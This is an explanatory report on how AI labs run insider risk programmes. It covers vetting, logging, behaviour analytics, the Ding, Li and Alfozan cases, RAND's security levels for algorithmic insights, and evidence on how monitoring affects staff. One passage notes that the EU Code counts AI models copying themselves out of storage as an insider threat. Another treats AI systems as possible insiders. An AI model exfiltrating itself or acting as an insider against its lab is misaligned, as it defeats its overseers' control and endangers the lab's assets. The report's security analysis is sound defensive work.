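# Insider risk programmes at AI labs: monitoring researchers without damaging research culture

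## What an insider risk programme is and how AI labs do research

An insider risk programme is the set of people, rules and tools that an organisation uses to prevent, detect and investigate harm by insiders. An insider is anyone with legitimate access to the organisation's premises, systems or information, whether or not they intend harm. AI labs, the companies that develop advanced AI models, now run such programmes. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was advertising for someone to lead one by March 2024. At a lab, the programme mainly protects model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which largely determine what it does. It also protects algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. Researchers handle both every day, and their work depends on wide access, candid argument and contact with outsiders. A programme that treats those habits as warning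 signs can damage the lab's research.

### Insiders and the harm they can do

Official definitions of an insider are broad. *Defining Insider Threats*, a guidance page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), includes anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them, such as contractors, repair workers and former employees. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper on what AI security can learn from the vetting and supervision of staff, use the word only for "a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways". Every researcher at a lab is an insider under CISA's definition, but very few are under Martin and Mercer's. The broad definition is safer for a lab to use with its own staff, because calling someone an insider in that sense doesn't accuse them of anything.

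The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (published at artificialintelligenceact.eu) defines insider threats with AI labs in mind. Its examples include senior management, "a senior member of the organisation's research team", other disgruntled employees and industrial spies who have infiltrated the company. The definition also covers accidental leaks and AI models that copy themselves out of storage. Martin and Mercer also extend the term to AI systems, but vetting, interviews and departure procedures are designed for people.

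Insiders can cause harm deliberately, carelessly or under coercion. Deliberate harm includes theft, sabotage, espionage and leaking, and CISA attributes it to a desire for personal gain or a grievance, for example over a missed promotion or dismissal. Some insiders work with outsiders, and Martin and Mercer think the most dangerous are those recruited and directed by a capable outside party, such as a hostile state.

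Careless harm is more ordinary than deliberate harm. CISA distinguishes negligent employees, who know the rules and ignore them, from those who make honest mistakes, such as mistyping an email address and sending a confidential file to a competitor. *Malicious Insider Threats*, an academic overview, says that training and better procedures may prevent honest mistakes, while negligence may call for efforts to make staff feel more engaged. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters, in a story carried by NDTV, that employees often modified the sandboxes in which researchers stress-test new models, and that the changes were not always checked for security holes. Those employees were trying to get their work done. OpenAI said that it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

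Coerced harm fits badly into the usual lists of insider threats, and CISA gives it no heading of its own. Martin and Mercer treat it as a matter of degree, asking how far an insider acts independently and how far an outsider manipulates, directs or coerces them. A researcher whose relatives abroad receive threats may knowingly copy a file without wanting the harm that results. The prospect of dismissal will do little to stop that person, but a safe way to report the pressure early might do more.

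The records on a company's systems seldom show which kind of harm is in progress. Rex Booth, security chief at SailPoint, which sells identity software for this problem, says in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) that when someone uses valid credentials, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake, or either of them from an intruder using a stolen account.

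### The parts of a programme

A programme covers a person's employment from application to departure, starting with vetting. OpenAI runs background checks on applicants, within the limits fair-chance laws set on using criminal records. According to Security Management's *EU Commission Releases Security Requirements for Advanced General-Purpose AI Providers*, providers under the EU Code check employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to the weights of unreleased models. Vetting reveals little about debts, grudges or threats that arise after hiring. Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders became harmful after they joined, and that deliberate infiltration is less common.

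Access control means deciding who may open which rooms, files and systems, and enforcing those decisions with passwords, badges and permissions. Its strictest form is compartmentalisation, which limits information to named people who need it. Martin and Mercer note that insiders typically acquire more access than their role gives them, so access control has to include removing permissions as well as granting them.

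Logging records what people do with their access. An OpenAI advertisement for an investigator lists door entries, visitor logs, device logs, activity on laptops and other endpoints, collaboration tools, and communications metadata (who contacted whom and when). That job covers manufacturing and suppliers, so the list does not show that OpenAI examines the same records for its researchers. Security teams usually gather logs in one security information and event management (SIEM) system, where they can compare a badge entry with a download made ten minutes later.

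Two kinds of software turn these records into alerts. Data-loss prevention looks for protected material leaving the organisation, for example in an email attachment, an upload to a personal cloud account or a copy to a USB stick. Depending on its settings, it blocks the transfer, warns the user or notifies the security team. It works best on material with a recognisable form, such as a weight file or a marked document, and cannot detect ideas that people take with them in their heads.

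Behaviour analytics compares a person's activity on company systems with an expected pattern and flags deviations. The pattern may come from the person's past activity or from colleagues in similar jobs. The software can detect activity that no written rule covers, but unusual activity may only mean that the person has started a new project.

Alert review means deciding which alerts deserve attention. In a workforce of honest staff, most alerts may be false alarms, triggered by people who have done nothing wrong. Mika Aalto, who runs the security-training company Hoxhunt, told SecureWorld that looking for insider threats is like finding "needles in boxes of needles", since everyone being monitored is an authorised user doing a job. Reviewers therefore spend part of their time adjusting the rules that generate alerts.

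If reviewers do not dismiss an alert, the organisation may investigate a particular person or event through interviews and a closer reading of records. The last stage is departure, when the organisation closes the person's accounts, collects equipment and reminds them of continuing duties of confidentiality. It may also check what they copied in their last weeks. CISA revised its general guide to insider threats on 9 September 2026, as Infosecurity Magazine reported, and added advice on dismissals and other hostile departures. SecureWorld describes such departures as a period of raised risk.

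It is uncertain how well these measures work. Martin and Mercer, who favour them, concede that only limited evidence supports many established personnel security practices, and they call the discipline immature compared with cyber security.

### What OpenAI's team does

Job advertisements are among the better public sources on how a lab staffs this work, though they describe what an employer wants done, which may differ from what the team does. OpenAI tied its early advertisement for an insider risk lead to a commitment it had made to the White House. The lead would combine data from several sources to find threats, develop indicators of risk, investigate suspicious activity with the legal and human resources (HR) departments, choose controls against data loss and teach staff about security. Candidates needed experience with SIEM and behaviour analytics.

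A later advertisement, OpenAI's *Insider Risk Investigator*, kept most of these duties and added writing reports and briefings for senior management and using open-source intelligence (information gathered from public sources). In 2025 OpenAI dismissed some members of the team, according to a report in The Information cited in Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*. The company confirmed the change and attributed it to the wider range of threats that came with growth.

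The emphasis has since moved towards engineering. In its listing for a *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response*, OpenAI seeks someone to automate detection and investigation "end-to-end", write and tune detection rules, and work on insider threats that include misuse of access, theft of intellectual property and new kinds of risk in the systems that run AI. The engineer gives evidence and technical advice to HR, Legal and other investigative teams, and must weigh preventive controls against the friction they cause users. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has recruited for similar work, and its listing for an *Insider Risk Investigator, Technical and Human Intelligence* mentions both technical analysis and "sensitive interviews".

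HR has its own investigators. OpenAI's *Senior Director, Employee Relations & Investigations* role is for a lawyer who oversees cases of harassment, retaliation, conflicts of interest and other policy breaches, and who consults Security among other departments. The same incident can therefore reach two teams, one working from system records and the other from a complaint about conduct.

This division of labour broadly matches official advice. CISA's January 2026 guidance recommends teams that draw on security, legal, HR and operational expertise, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New CISA Guidance Targets Insider Threat Risks*. The list does not include research leaders, and OpenAI's three insider risk advertisements do not name them as partners either, although the security team's stated principles include "enabling researchers". This is a gap for a lab, because judging whether a download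 was odd takes someone who knows the research.

### Disclosed monitoring, covert monitoring and confidential investigation

Monitoring is disclosed if the organisation has told its staff that it exists, what it is for and broadly what it covers. It is covert if the organisation conceals its existence or kind from the staff it covers. A confidential investigation is a time-limited inquiry into a specific suspicion. Investigators keep it secret from the person under investigation, under rules that staff know in advance.

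Suppose a lab tells everyone that it records each download from the store where it keeps model weights, and explains why. This is disclosed monitoring, even if the lab does not reveal how many downloads trigger an alert. If the lab also records private messages in the company chat without telling staff, that is covert monitoring. Now suppose an alert leads two investigators to spend three weeks on one engineer's download records, under a written policy that the engineer could read on joining. This is a confidential investigation, because the engineer does not know about it but does know that such investigations happen, what can start one and which records it may use.

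Covert monitoring and confidential investigation both involve secrecy, so a reason for one can be mistaken for a reason for the other. A suspect who hears of an inquiry may destroy evidence, so there is a case for keeping the inquiry quiet until investigators have secured the records. That risk does not justify hiding from thousands of employees, none of them under suspicion, that the company reads their chat messages. An inquiry is also limited in time, whereas covert monitoring of a whole staff can continue indefinitely.

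Covert monitoring and confidential investigation can overlap in practice. If an investigator on a confidential case installs on a suspect's laptop a kind of recording software that staff have never heard of, the investigator is using covert means. Open-source intelligence is also hard to classify. OpenAI has publicly advertised for an investigator who uses it, but employees can't learn from a job advertisement what the team may read about them or when.

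### How AI labs do research

The labs' working habits come largely from universities. Machine-learning scientists have traditionally discussed their research in the open, and Reuters reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open culture, partly to attract staff and partly because it fosters the creativity behind breakthroughs. *Reflections on OpenAI*, published on calv.info, is a detailed first-hand account by an engineer who worked there from May 2024 until the summer of 2025 and helped launch Codex, the company's coding agent. He found research strongly "bottoms-up". When he asked about the plan for the next quarter, he was told there wasn't one. A senior colleague told him to think of each researcher as a "mini-executive", and small groups started projects without asking permission. The account is one engineer's view, and he is sympathetic to the company.

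Shared code supports this way of working. OpenAI has kept most of its code in a single repository, called a monorepo. A newcomer can search it for a working example, and someone tracing a bug can follow it into another team's code. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone with access to the code could also see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and disorder may once have made sensitive material harder to find, but AI agents can now search through that much code. An outsider who takes over an employee's account can see the same material. Three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI said they reached the monorepo in July 2026 after breaking into several employees' ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls,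 and that the monorepo contains neither the model weights nor the critical details of its models.

Staff at AI labs talk informally in company-wide chat. The engineer who writes at calv.info received only about ten emails while at OpenAI, because everything ran on the messaging service Slack, where senior executives regularly joined discussions. A junior researcher in such a channel can watch a decision take shape and object to it, but the channel also accumulates a searchable record of half-finished ideas. In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about its GPT-4 model. The company said in its defence that the intruder had reached only the Slack channels open to all staff, which shows that even those channels could contain sensitive information.

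Internal documents have been similarly easy to find. The five people told Reuters that OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on Slack and on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code. Broad access to these documents helps teams avoid repeating each other's failed experiments and lets people outside a project challenge its conclusions. It also lets one person with a single account piece together what the whole company is researching. AI tools that search internal documents make this faster. Prosecutors say an engineer charged in October 2026 with bugging an OpenAI conference room had used such a tool to look up executives' travel. OpenAI says it has restricted access to sensitive work.

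The labs' openness is mostly internal. The engineer at calv.info called OpenAI "a very secretive place", where he couldn't tell anyone outside in detail what he was working on and several Slack workspaces had different permissions. The internal openness is also shrinking. In August 2026, according to one of Reuters' sources, the executive in charge of securing OpenAI's internal systems moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned that April, argued on X that competition prevents AI leaders from giving up speed for security.

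People change jobs often. OpenAI grew from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in the engineer's first year, and by the end of it he had been there longer than about 70% of his colleagues. Many engineers came from Meta, and he recognised their habits in the software, including an in-house rebuild of TAO, a data system that Meta uses. This movement spreads good methods quickly and helps every lab when it hires, but every lab also loses algorithmic insights that departing staff remember, which data-loss software cannot prevent. People also move quickly within the company. When the Codex team asked for help to meet its launch date, two engineers from ChatGPT joined the next day, which would have abruptly changed their normal pattern of file access.

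Movement between labs also creates friendships across them, since anyone who has changed employers has former colleagues at a competitor. These friends can warn each other about dead ends, share news of jobs and compare worries about safety. They can also accidentally reveal a result over dinner, where no company system will record it. How much researchers may tell outsiders is disputed, most visibly since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reported that the company attributed the dismissals to the researchers' handling of sensitive information.

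### Curiosity and theft in the same log

Methods spread from one team to another at AI labs when researchers look at each other's work without being asked to. A researcher who trains language models might hear that an image generation team's training runs rarely fail, and open that team's code to find out why. She might read sixty files, copy two functions into her notes and search the chat for the discussion behind them. Labs need more of this, because teams can otherwise duplicate each other's work. The engineer at calv.info came across about half a dozen separate libraries for jobs such as managing queues, and three or four rival prototypes of Codex.

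The log of that afternoon shows an employee reading a large number of files outside her own project, copying some of them and searching for related documents. Someone planning to take the image team's methods to a competitor would start the same way. Data-loss prevention software raises no alert because nothing has left the company, but behaviour analytics may well raise one. An analyst who learns that she has a friend at another lab or recently had a job interview may grow more suspicious, although both are common in her profession.

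The lab could close the image team's code to her, but it would lose whatever she would have found there. It could ignore this kind of reading, but then a thief could read the code just as freely. Or an analyst could ask her what she was doing, which would probably settle the matter in five minutes. Asking is easy if staff already know that the lab logs access to code. If the logging is covert, asking would reveal it, so the analyst must either drop the alert or watch her for longer.

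## Deciding what to protect and who needs access

A lab can reduce the problem of telling curiosity from theft by letting fewer people open its most sensitive material. A researcher who can't open a file can't copy it, so no analyst has to study her habits to check that she hasn't. The lab first has to decide what most needs protecting and who uses it for their work. The public cases of suspected insiders at AI companies are a reasonable place to start, though they are few and include only people who were caught or accused.

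### Three cases at AI companies

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, and his job gave him access to confidential information about the data centres that train the company's AI models. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of it to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's custom chips and the software that makes thousands of them work as one machine. During the same period he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and began founding his own. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer. The March 2024 indictment says that after Google learned he had presented himself as a start-up's chief executive at an investor event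 in Beijing, it searched his network history and found the year of uploads.

A federal jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he ruled the evidence could not prove that Ding knew or intended, while he was taking the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. The theft convictions stand, and Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to 12 months less a day, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing. Because the espionage convictions were thrown out, the case is weak evidence of state infiltration. It is better evidence of how little skill an insider needs. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria described the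 theft in his August ruling as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. Its complaint alleges that he copied confidential files about the Grok chatbot from his work laptop in July, after accepting a job at OpenAI, and that he admitted taking files when the company confronted him. These are one party's claims in a civil suit. If they are true, Li used an engineer's normal access in his last days at the company, the period that departure procedures are supposed to cover.

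The OpenAI case concerns eavesdropping rather than copying. Abdulrahman Alfozan had been an engineer there since July 2025. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized recorder, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The News International's *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer accused of planting hidden recording device in office*, which summarises the FBI complaint, dates the recorder's installation to about 28 September. Staff found it during a routine check, according to a Financial Times report cited in Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*. They then put a camera in the room, which allegedly filmed Alfozan on 5 October checking the spot where the recorder had been. That day, staff also found a second recorder in a bag he had left in the office. The FBI arrested him on 9 October,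 and a court unsealed the complaint on 13 October.

Prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with using a device to intercept conversations. In a 23 November filing, they alleged that his personal computer held dozens of recordings made at OpenAI throughout September, many of them covering possible trade secrets (The Straits Times, *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*). Staff found the recorder behind a television only about two days after it was put there, so if the allegation is right, earlier recording went unnoticed for weeks.

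Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. His lawyers describe him as an over-curious tinkerer. Prosecutors say he was in frequent contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him, but their October filing does not claim that the royal told him to plant anything, according to Dnews' *OpenAI*. Chhabria, who is also hearing this case, questioned in November whether Alfozan should stay in custody unless the government disclosed evidence for a more serious charge. No court has decided whether the allegations are true.

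In all three cases, the accused allegedly started with access that came with the job. Ding could open the documents, Li had a company laptop, and Alfozan could walk around the office. A programme that guarded only model weights would have missed both Ding, who took technical documents about chips and data centres, and Alfozan, who is accused of recording conversations. OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026).

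### Why weights and insights need different protection

Weights are large files, which a lab can keep in a few places. RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five levels of security for them in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The second level already requires labs to store weights only on servers, not on laptops, which rules out most attacks through people's own machines. A frontier model's weights are also too large to photograph or read out over the phone.

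Algorithmic insights are much harder to confine. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's earlier scheme to cover them. The same training method may exist in code, in an internal document and in its inventors' memories, so a thief can copy the code, steal the document or get an inventor to talk. Some insights take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement, while others fit into a few sentences, and the more valuable ones are not necessarily longer. Participants in the RAND study pointed out that the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

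Stolen weights also give the thief only one model, though it works at once on suitable hardware, whereas a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had stolen it before publication could have made each of their later models more useful. Using a stolen insight takes computers, data and engineers. A competing lab or a well-funded state has these, but a lone thief would have to find a buyer.

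A lab can protect weights mainly through engineering, by tightly controlling a few servers that most researchers rarely need to access directly. To protect insights, it has to limit what its researchers read and say to each other, which interferes far more with research. The two assets don't need the same level of protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a lab might reasonably apply the fourth level to its weights and only the second to its insights if it thinks adversaries are more likely to go after the weights.

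The list of protected insights can also be shorter than a security team might want. Some insights give a lab an advantage for only a few weeks before someone else finds them, while others give one for years. Outsiders can infer some insights from a released model's behaviour, so secrecy inside the company does little to protect them. Strict limits make sense for insights that are valuable, long-lasting and impossible to infer from outside. Researchers can identify these better than security staff can.

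### RAND's five levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 attack vectors, meaning techniques for obtaining insights without authorisation. They took 38 from the earlier report on weights and added six that matter because people can pass on insights in words or pictures. The new ones include risks from former employees, drawing information out of someone in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and surveillance from inside a building, such as planting a recorder in a conference room.

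Experts answered yes or no on whether each technique was feasible for each of five classes of adversary. The weakest is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000, and the strongest is a top-priority state operation with about a thousand people and up to $1 billion. The researchers combined the answers and converted them to a scale from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). A score of 5 therefore probably means that nearly all the experts thought an attack feasible, and is weaker evidence of how easy they thought it would be. Several techniques, including the use of exposed passwords and of former employees, scored as feasible even for amateurs because they depend on the defender's mistakes.

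The researchers used these judgements to define five cumulative insight security levels, each meant to stop the matching class of adversary. The first adds no personnel measures, and the fifth includes government-style clearance, travel restrictions and living quarters on site. The practical options for most labs are the three levels in between.

| Level | Adversary it should stop | Personnel measures it adds | Access limits it adds |
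|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Exit procedures, security training, whistleblower protection | Access by role; sensitive research shared only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Screening of new hires, spot checks on security compliance, behaviour analytics | Just-in-time access to privileged accounts; formal compartments |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Insider-risk surveillance, travel rules, reporting of relationships, compulsory holidays and job rotation, review of publications and social media, limits on remote work, searches on leaving secure areas | Two-person or team access to the most sensitive insights; encryption that separates compartments |

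Under the personnel measures, a company at level 3 looks at what people do with its systems, and at level 4 it also asks where they travel and whom they know. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place insiders acting for themselves at level 3, alongside criminal groups, and reserve level 4 for the ordinary operations of capable states. A lab that worries mostly about a resentful or departing employee therefore can't use the RAND scheme to justify asking researchers about their relationships. It would first have to argue that a foreign intelligence service is likely to target those researchers' particular insights.

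### What the experts agreed on and what they disputed

The study is based on eight interviews, a review of published work and a May 2025 workshop in San Francisco, with ten participants in person and ten contributing separately. The experts agreed that compartmentalisation is the foundation of protecting insights, and that insiders and human spying are among the main risks. They also largely agreed on the contents of the first two levels, which are mostly good practice that many companies already follow.

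Some participants from conventional cyber security doubted that soundproofed rooms and shielding against radio signals were worth the money, while those from intelligence work mostly considered them essential for defending against states. The recorder at OpenAI lends some support to both views. Someone apparently wanted to hear what executives were saying, but soundproofing doesn't stop a microphone that is already in the room, and staff found this one by looking behind the television.

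The sharper dispute was over measures that slow research down or damage an organisation's culture. Participants on both sides generally agreed that strong security was needed and that it would have these drawbacks, but they disagreed about whether the benefit justified them at a particular organisation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that question open because the answer depends on how much the insights are worth and who wants them, neither of which they try to estimate.

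The workshop's membership limits its conclusions. Of the 20 participants, the report lists eight under security engineering or security leadership and three under human intelligence attacks, but only one under AI research and one under AI safety. The group knew much more about how a spy might obtain an insight than it knew first-hand about how a research team works once half its members can no longer read the other half's code. The ratings are also opinions, and the study did not test whether labs that adopted a measure lost fewer secrets. The participants' agreement on compartmentalisation is a good reason to consider it, but a lab still has to find out for itself how much compartments would hinder its research.

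### Restricting access instead of watching people

Up to a point, a lab can limit access instead of monitoring people, though security teams often treat the two as a single measure. When fewer people can open a document, the lab has fewer people's use of it to monitor. Restricting access also doesn't require judging anyone's character. A researcher who loses access to a project she has never worked on has less reason to feel accused than one who learns that software is scoring her behaviour.

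With just-in-time access, nobody has permanent permission. An engineer who needs a system requests access, gives a reason, and receives it for a few hours or days, after which it expires automatically. A stolen account therefore gives no access to that system for most of the year. The level 3 version covers privileged accounts, such as those of administrators who can change a system's settings, and causes little disruption because people seldom need such powers. Extending the method to ordinary reading would disrupt work more. An engineer tracing a fault at midnight might have to wait until morning for approval, and a researcher who only suspects that another team's code contains something useful may not bother to ask.

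Two-person approval requires a second employee to agree before an action goes ahead, so an insider has to deceive or recruit a colleague. It suits rare and serious actions, such as copying weights out of their protected store, but works badly for everyday reading. If a researcher needs a colleague's consent for every file, the colleague will soon start clicking "approve" without looking, and the requirement will slow work without protecting the files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce two-person approval for insights only at level 4, and only for the most sensitive ones.

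Compartmentalisation is the strictest way to limit access, and OpenAI has tried it under the name "tenting". The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that staff developing the o1 model, then code-named Strawberry, had to check that colleagues were in the "Strawberry tent" before discussing it in shared parts of the office. One person told the newspaper that people at first had access to either everything or nothing, and that the company later learned to give staff access to particular pieces of work. Under the early all-or-nothing approach, someone who needs one result from a secret project must either join the whole project, which defeats the purpose, or do without the result.

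Compartments can also increase monitoring. At level 3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend both setting boundaries between compartments and watching the information that flows across them. A lab with many small compartments may therefore end up policing every conversation between them. It can avoid policing most conversations by drawing a few large compartments around the insights on its short list.

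OpenAI's shared code repository is at the opposite extreme from a tent, and people who have worked with it disagree about how dangerous it is. The five people who described it to Reuters, in a story carried by NDTV, also said that employees had raised security concerns with senior leaders and the board since before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, warned in an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. OpenAI says that it invests heavily in security and points to its separate, restricted repositories.

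Both accounts could be accurate. The separate repositories may protect what OpenAI considers most valuable, while the shared one still exposes details of many other projects. The disagreement would then be about how much the remaining code matters. The critics have reason to worry, because RAND found that important insights can be very small, and a useful training trick could sit in a file nobody thought to move. But the five sources are anonymous and OpenAI has a reputation to defend, so outsiders can't tell how much sensitive material is left in the shared code.

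A lab's access limits have to apply to its AI tools as well. A coding assistant that can read the entire codebase may suggest a few lines from a restricted project to someone outside it, without anyone intending a leak. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan used Codex, OpenAI's own tool, to search for details of the company's meetings with Saudi officials, including related Slack messages. An assistant should be able to retrieve only what the person using it is allowed to open. Labs should also consider who can see calendars and meeting room bookings, since an eavesdropper could use them to find out who is meeting in which room.

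### A repository with 2,000 readers and 150 users

Suppose 2,000 employees can read a repository containing a lab's best training methods, but only 150 of them need it for their work. The lab can leave access as it is and monitor everyone, or it can limit access to those 150 and let others in when they have a reason. Limiting access reduces the number of accounts that a thief could misuse or an outside hacker could take over by 92.5%.

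Invented but plausible figures show how much staff time each choice would take. If monitoring produces one false alarm per reader per year and each takes half an hour to resolve, 2,000 readers would generate about 38 false alarms a week and 1,000 hours of work a year, while 150 readers would generate about three a week and 75 hours a year.

People outside the smaller group will sometimes need the code. If they make 1,200 requests a year, each for two weeks of access, and each request takes an approver five minutes, approvals would take 100 hours a year. At any time, about 46 people would have temporary access in addition to the 150, which would raise the time spent on false alarms to roughly 98 hours. The total would be about 200 hours a year, a fifth of the time needed to monitor everyone.

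That comparison assumes nobody has to wait for approval. If each request holds a researcher up for a full working day, the lab loses 1,200 days of research a year, or 9,600 hours at eight hours a day. Cutting access then takes almost ten times as many hours as monitoring everyone. The true loss would be smaller, because researchers can usually do something else while they wait. Even so, the speed of approval affects the result more than any other number in the comparison. The lab could grant most requests automatically once the person has typed a reason, record them, and send only unusual ones to a human.

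The figures also leave out researchers who would once have discovered a project by browsing the repository, but who won't request access now because they don't know it exists. The lab can reduce this loss by publishing a short description of each restricted project and the name of someone to ask. It can also move general tools, such as code for loading data, into a repository that stays open to all 2,000 people. If the sensitive methods are a small part of the code, separating them from the rest may help research more than any approval system could.

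Limiting access also helps if a case reaches court. Ding's defence argued that many of the documents he took were available to a wide range of Google's employees and contractors, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury rejected the argument, but a lab that had limited its documents to the people who used them would not have had to answer it.

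Even so, restricting access can't completely replace monitoring. The 150 people who keep their access understand the methods best and could do the most with them at a competitor. Ding's job involved the kind of technology he stole, so tighter limits might have reduced what he could take but not stopped him. The lab would still need to record access by the remaining readers, and regularly review the list to remove people who have moved to other projects.

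For this repository, it is better to reduce the number of people with access, grant others temporary access within minutes, and log the activity of those who keep access. Until a lab can approve requests that quickly, it should move the few most valuable methods out of the repository, then leave the rest open and log its use.

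## Predicting how researchers respond to monitoring

The 150 people who keep their access to the repository will know that the lab records what they open. Some may hesitate before copying files they have no use for. Others may stop reading beyond their own project, or stop doing favours for a company that seems to suspect them. The lab has to guess which reaction will dominate before it decides how much to log. Most of the evidence on how people respond to monitoring comes from students, waiters, factory workers and office staff, so the lab also has to judge how far researchers resemble them.

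### Deterrence and crowding out

Deterrence theory predicts that people misbehave less when they expect to be caught. Crowding-out theory predicts that people who feel distrusted put in less effort and feel less bound by rules, because outside control displaces their own reasons for behaving well.

Both predictions can be right about the same person. Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013), in *Cleaning House*, a study of theft by restaurant staff, assume that an employee weighs the proceeds of stealing against the chance of punishment and the moral discomfort of doing it. In a simplified form, the employee steals when

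*b* > *pL* + *m*

where *b* is the gain from stealing, *p* the chance of being caught as the employee sees it, *L* the loss if caught, and *m* the moral cost. Monitoring raises *p*. If it also makes the employee feel distrusted, it may lower *m*. Theft becomes less attractive only if *pL* rises by more than *m* falls.

Suppose an engineer could gain 100 from selling a file, would lose 500 if caught, thinks he has a 10% chance of being caught, and would feel guilt equivalent to losing 60. His expected loss from stealing is 50 + 60 = 110, so he doesn't do it. The company then installs software that raises the chance of detection to 15%. If his guilt stays the same, his expected loss rises to 135, which deters him more. But if he resents the software and his guilt drops to 20, his expected loss falls to 75 + 20 = 95, and stealing becomes worthwhile. A system that raised the chance of detection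 to 30% would have deterred him however much he resented it. On this model, a company does worst with monitoring that offends people but is unlikely to catch them.

The inequality covers only misconduct. Most researchers presumably wouldn't steal for any sum they are likely to be offered, so monitoring can't make them more honest. But it can affect how much they do beyond what their contracts require, such as reviewing a colleague's code, admitting a mistake or passing a hunch to another team.

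### The hidden costs of control

Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested how distrust affects voluntary effort in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). They anonymously paired student volunteers in Zurich. One student in each pair, here called the worker, started with 120 points, and the other, the employer, started with none. The worker decided how many points to give up, and the employer received two points for each.

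Before the worker chose how much to give, the employer could leave the choice free or impose a minimum, which was 10 in one version. A purely selfish worker would give nothing without the minimum and exactly 10 with it, so an employer who expected selfishness would always impose it and earn 20 points instead of none. Workers said in advance what they would give in each case, so Falk and Kosfeld could compare how the same person responded to trust and to control.

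On average, workers gave 23.0 points when left free and 17.5 when the employer imposed the minimum, so employers earned about 46 points by trusting workers and about 35 by controlling them. With a minimum of 5, the gap was wider, with workers giving 25.1 points when trusted and 12.2 when controlled. With a minimum of 20, workers gave more when controlled (25.4 points) than when trusted (17.4), because the extra points that selfish workers had to give exceeded the amount the others held back. Mild control was the worst choice for the employer, as in the example of the engineer.

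Later experiments suggest the effect is weaker and more conditional. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012) repeated the two milder versions four times with 476 students. They found hidden costs again, but these were usually too small to outweigh the benefits of control. In another experiment, the two parties could first agree informally on what each would do. Control still reduced what workers gave when it applied only to them, but the hidden cost disappeared when the binding minimum applied to both sides.

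These games involve no monitoring. The minimum limits what a worker can do, so it is more like an access restriction than a log. The players are also strangers who will not meet again, while a researcher may interpret a new control in light of years of experience with an employer. The experiments do show that some people respond to a sign of distrust by giving less, even when they gain little or nothing by doing so.

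### Theft monitoring in restaurants

The best field evidence for deterrence comes from 392 restaurants in 38 American states. The restaurants belonged to five chains and adopted software called Restaurant Guard, which searches till records for six kinds of theft by waiters and bar staff. In the most common kind, a server takes payment for a drink, moves the drink to the bill of a new customer who has ordered the same thing, and keeps the difference. Managers received a weekly report naming the servers involved.

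Pierce and colleagues had data from March 2010 to February 2012. The installers' travel schedule appears to have determined when each restaurant got the software, more than theft at the restaurant did. The researchers could therefore compare the change at restaurants that had just adopted it with the change over the same weeks at restaurants still waiting. The vendor also ran its detection software over old records, so the researchers could measure theft before managers received any reports.

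After installation, identifiable theft fell by about $24 a week per restaurant, or 22%. Revenue rose by $2,975 a week, about 7%, and drink sales by 10.5%. Tips rose slightly as a share of the bill, which suggests service had not suffered. The effects lasted through the three months that the researchers tracked separately. They also ran the analysis 60 times with the installation dates shuffled among restaurants, and none of those runs produced a revenue effect nearly as large.

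Staff turnover explains little of this. Servers who had stolen before were more likely to leave, but those who stayed stole less and sold about $2 more an hour. Few managers dismissed anyone, because training replacements was expensive and they feared that accusations would cause resentment. Most seem to have mentioned or announced the system to staff, hoping that theft would stop.

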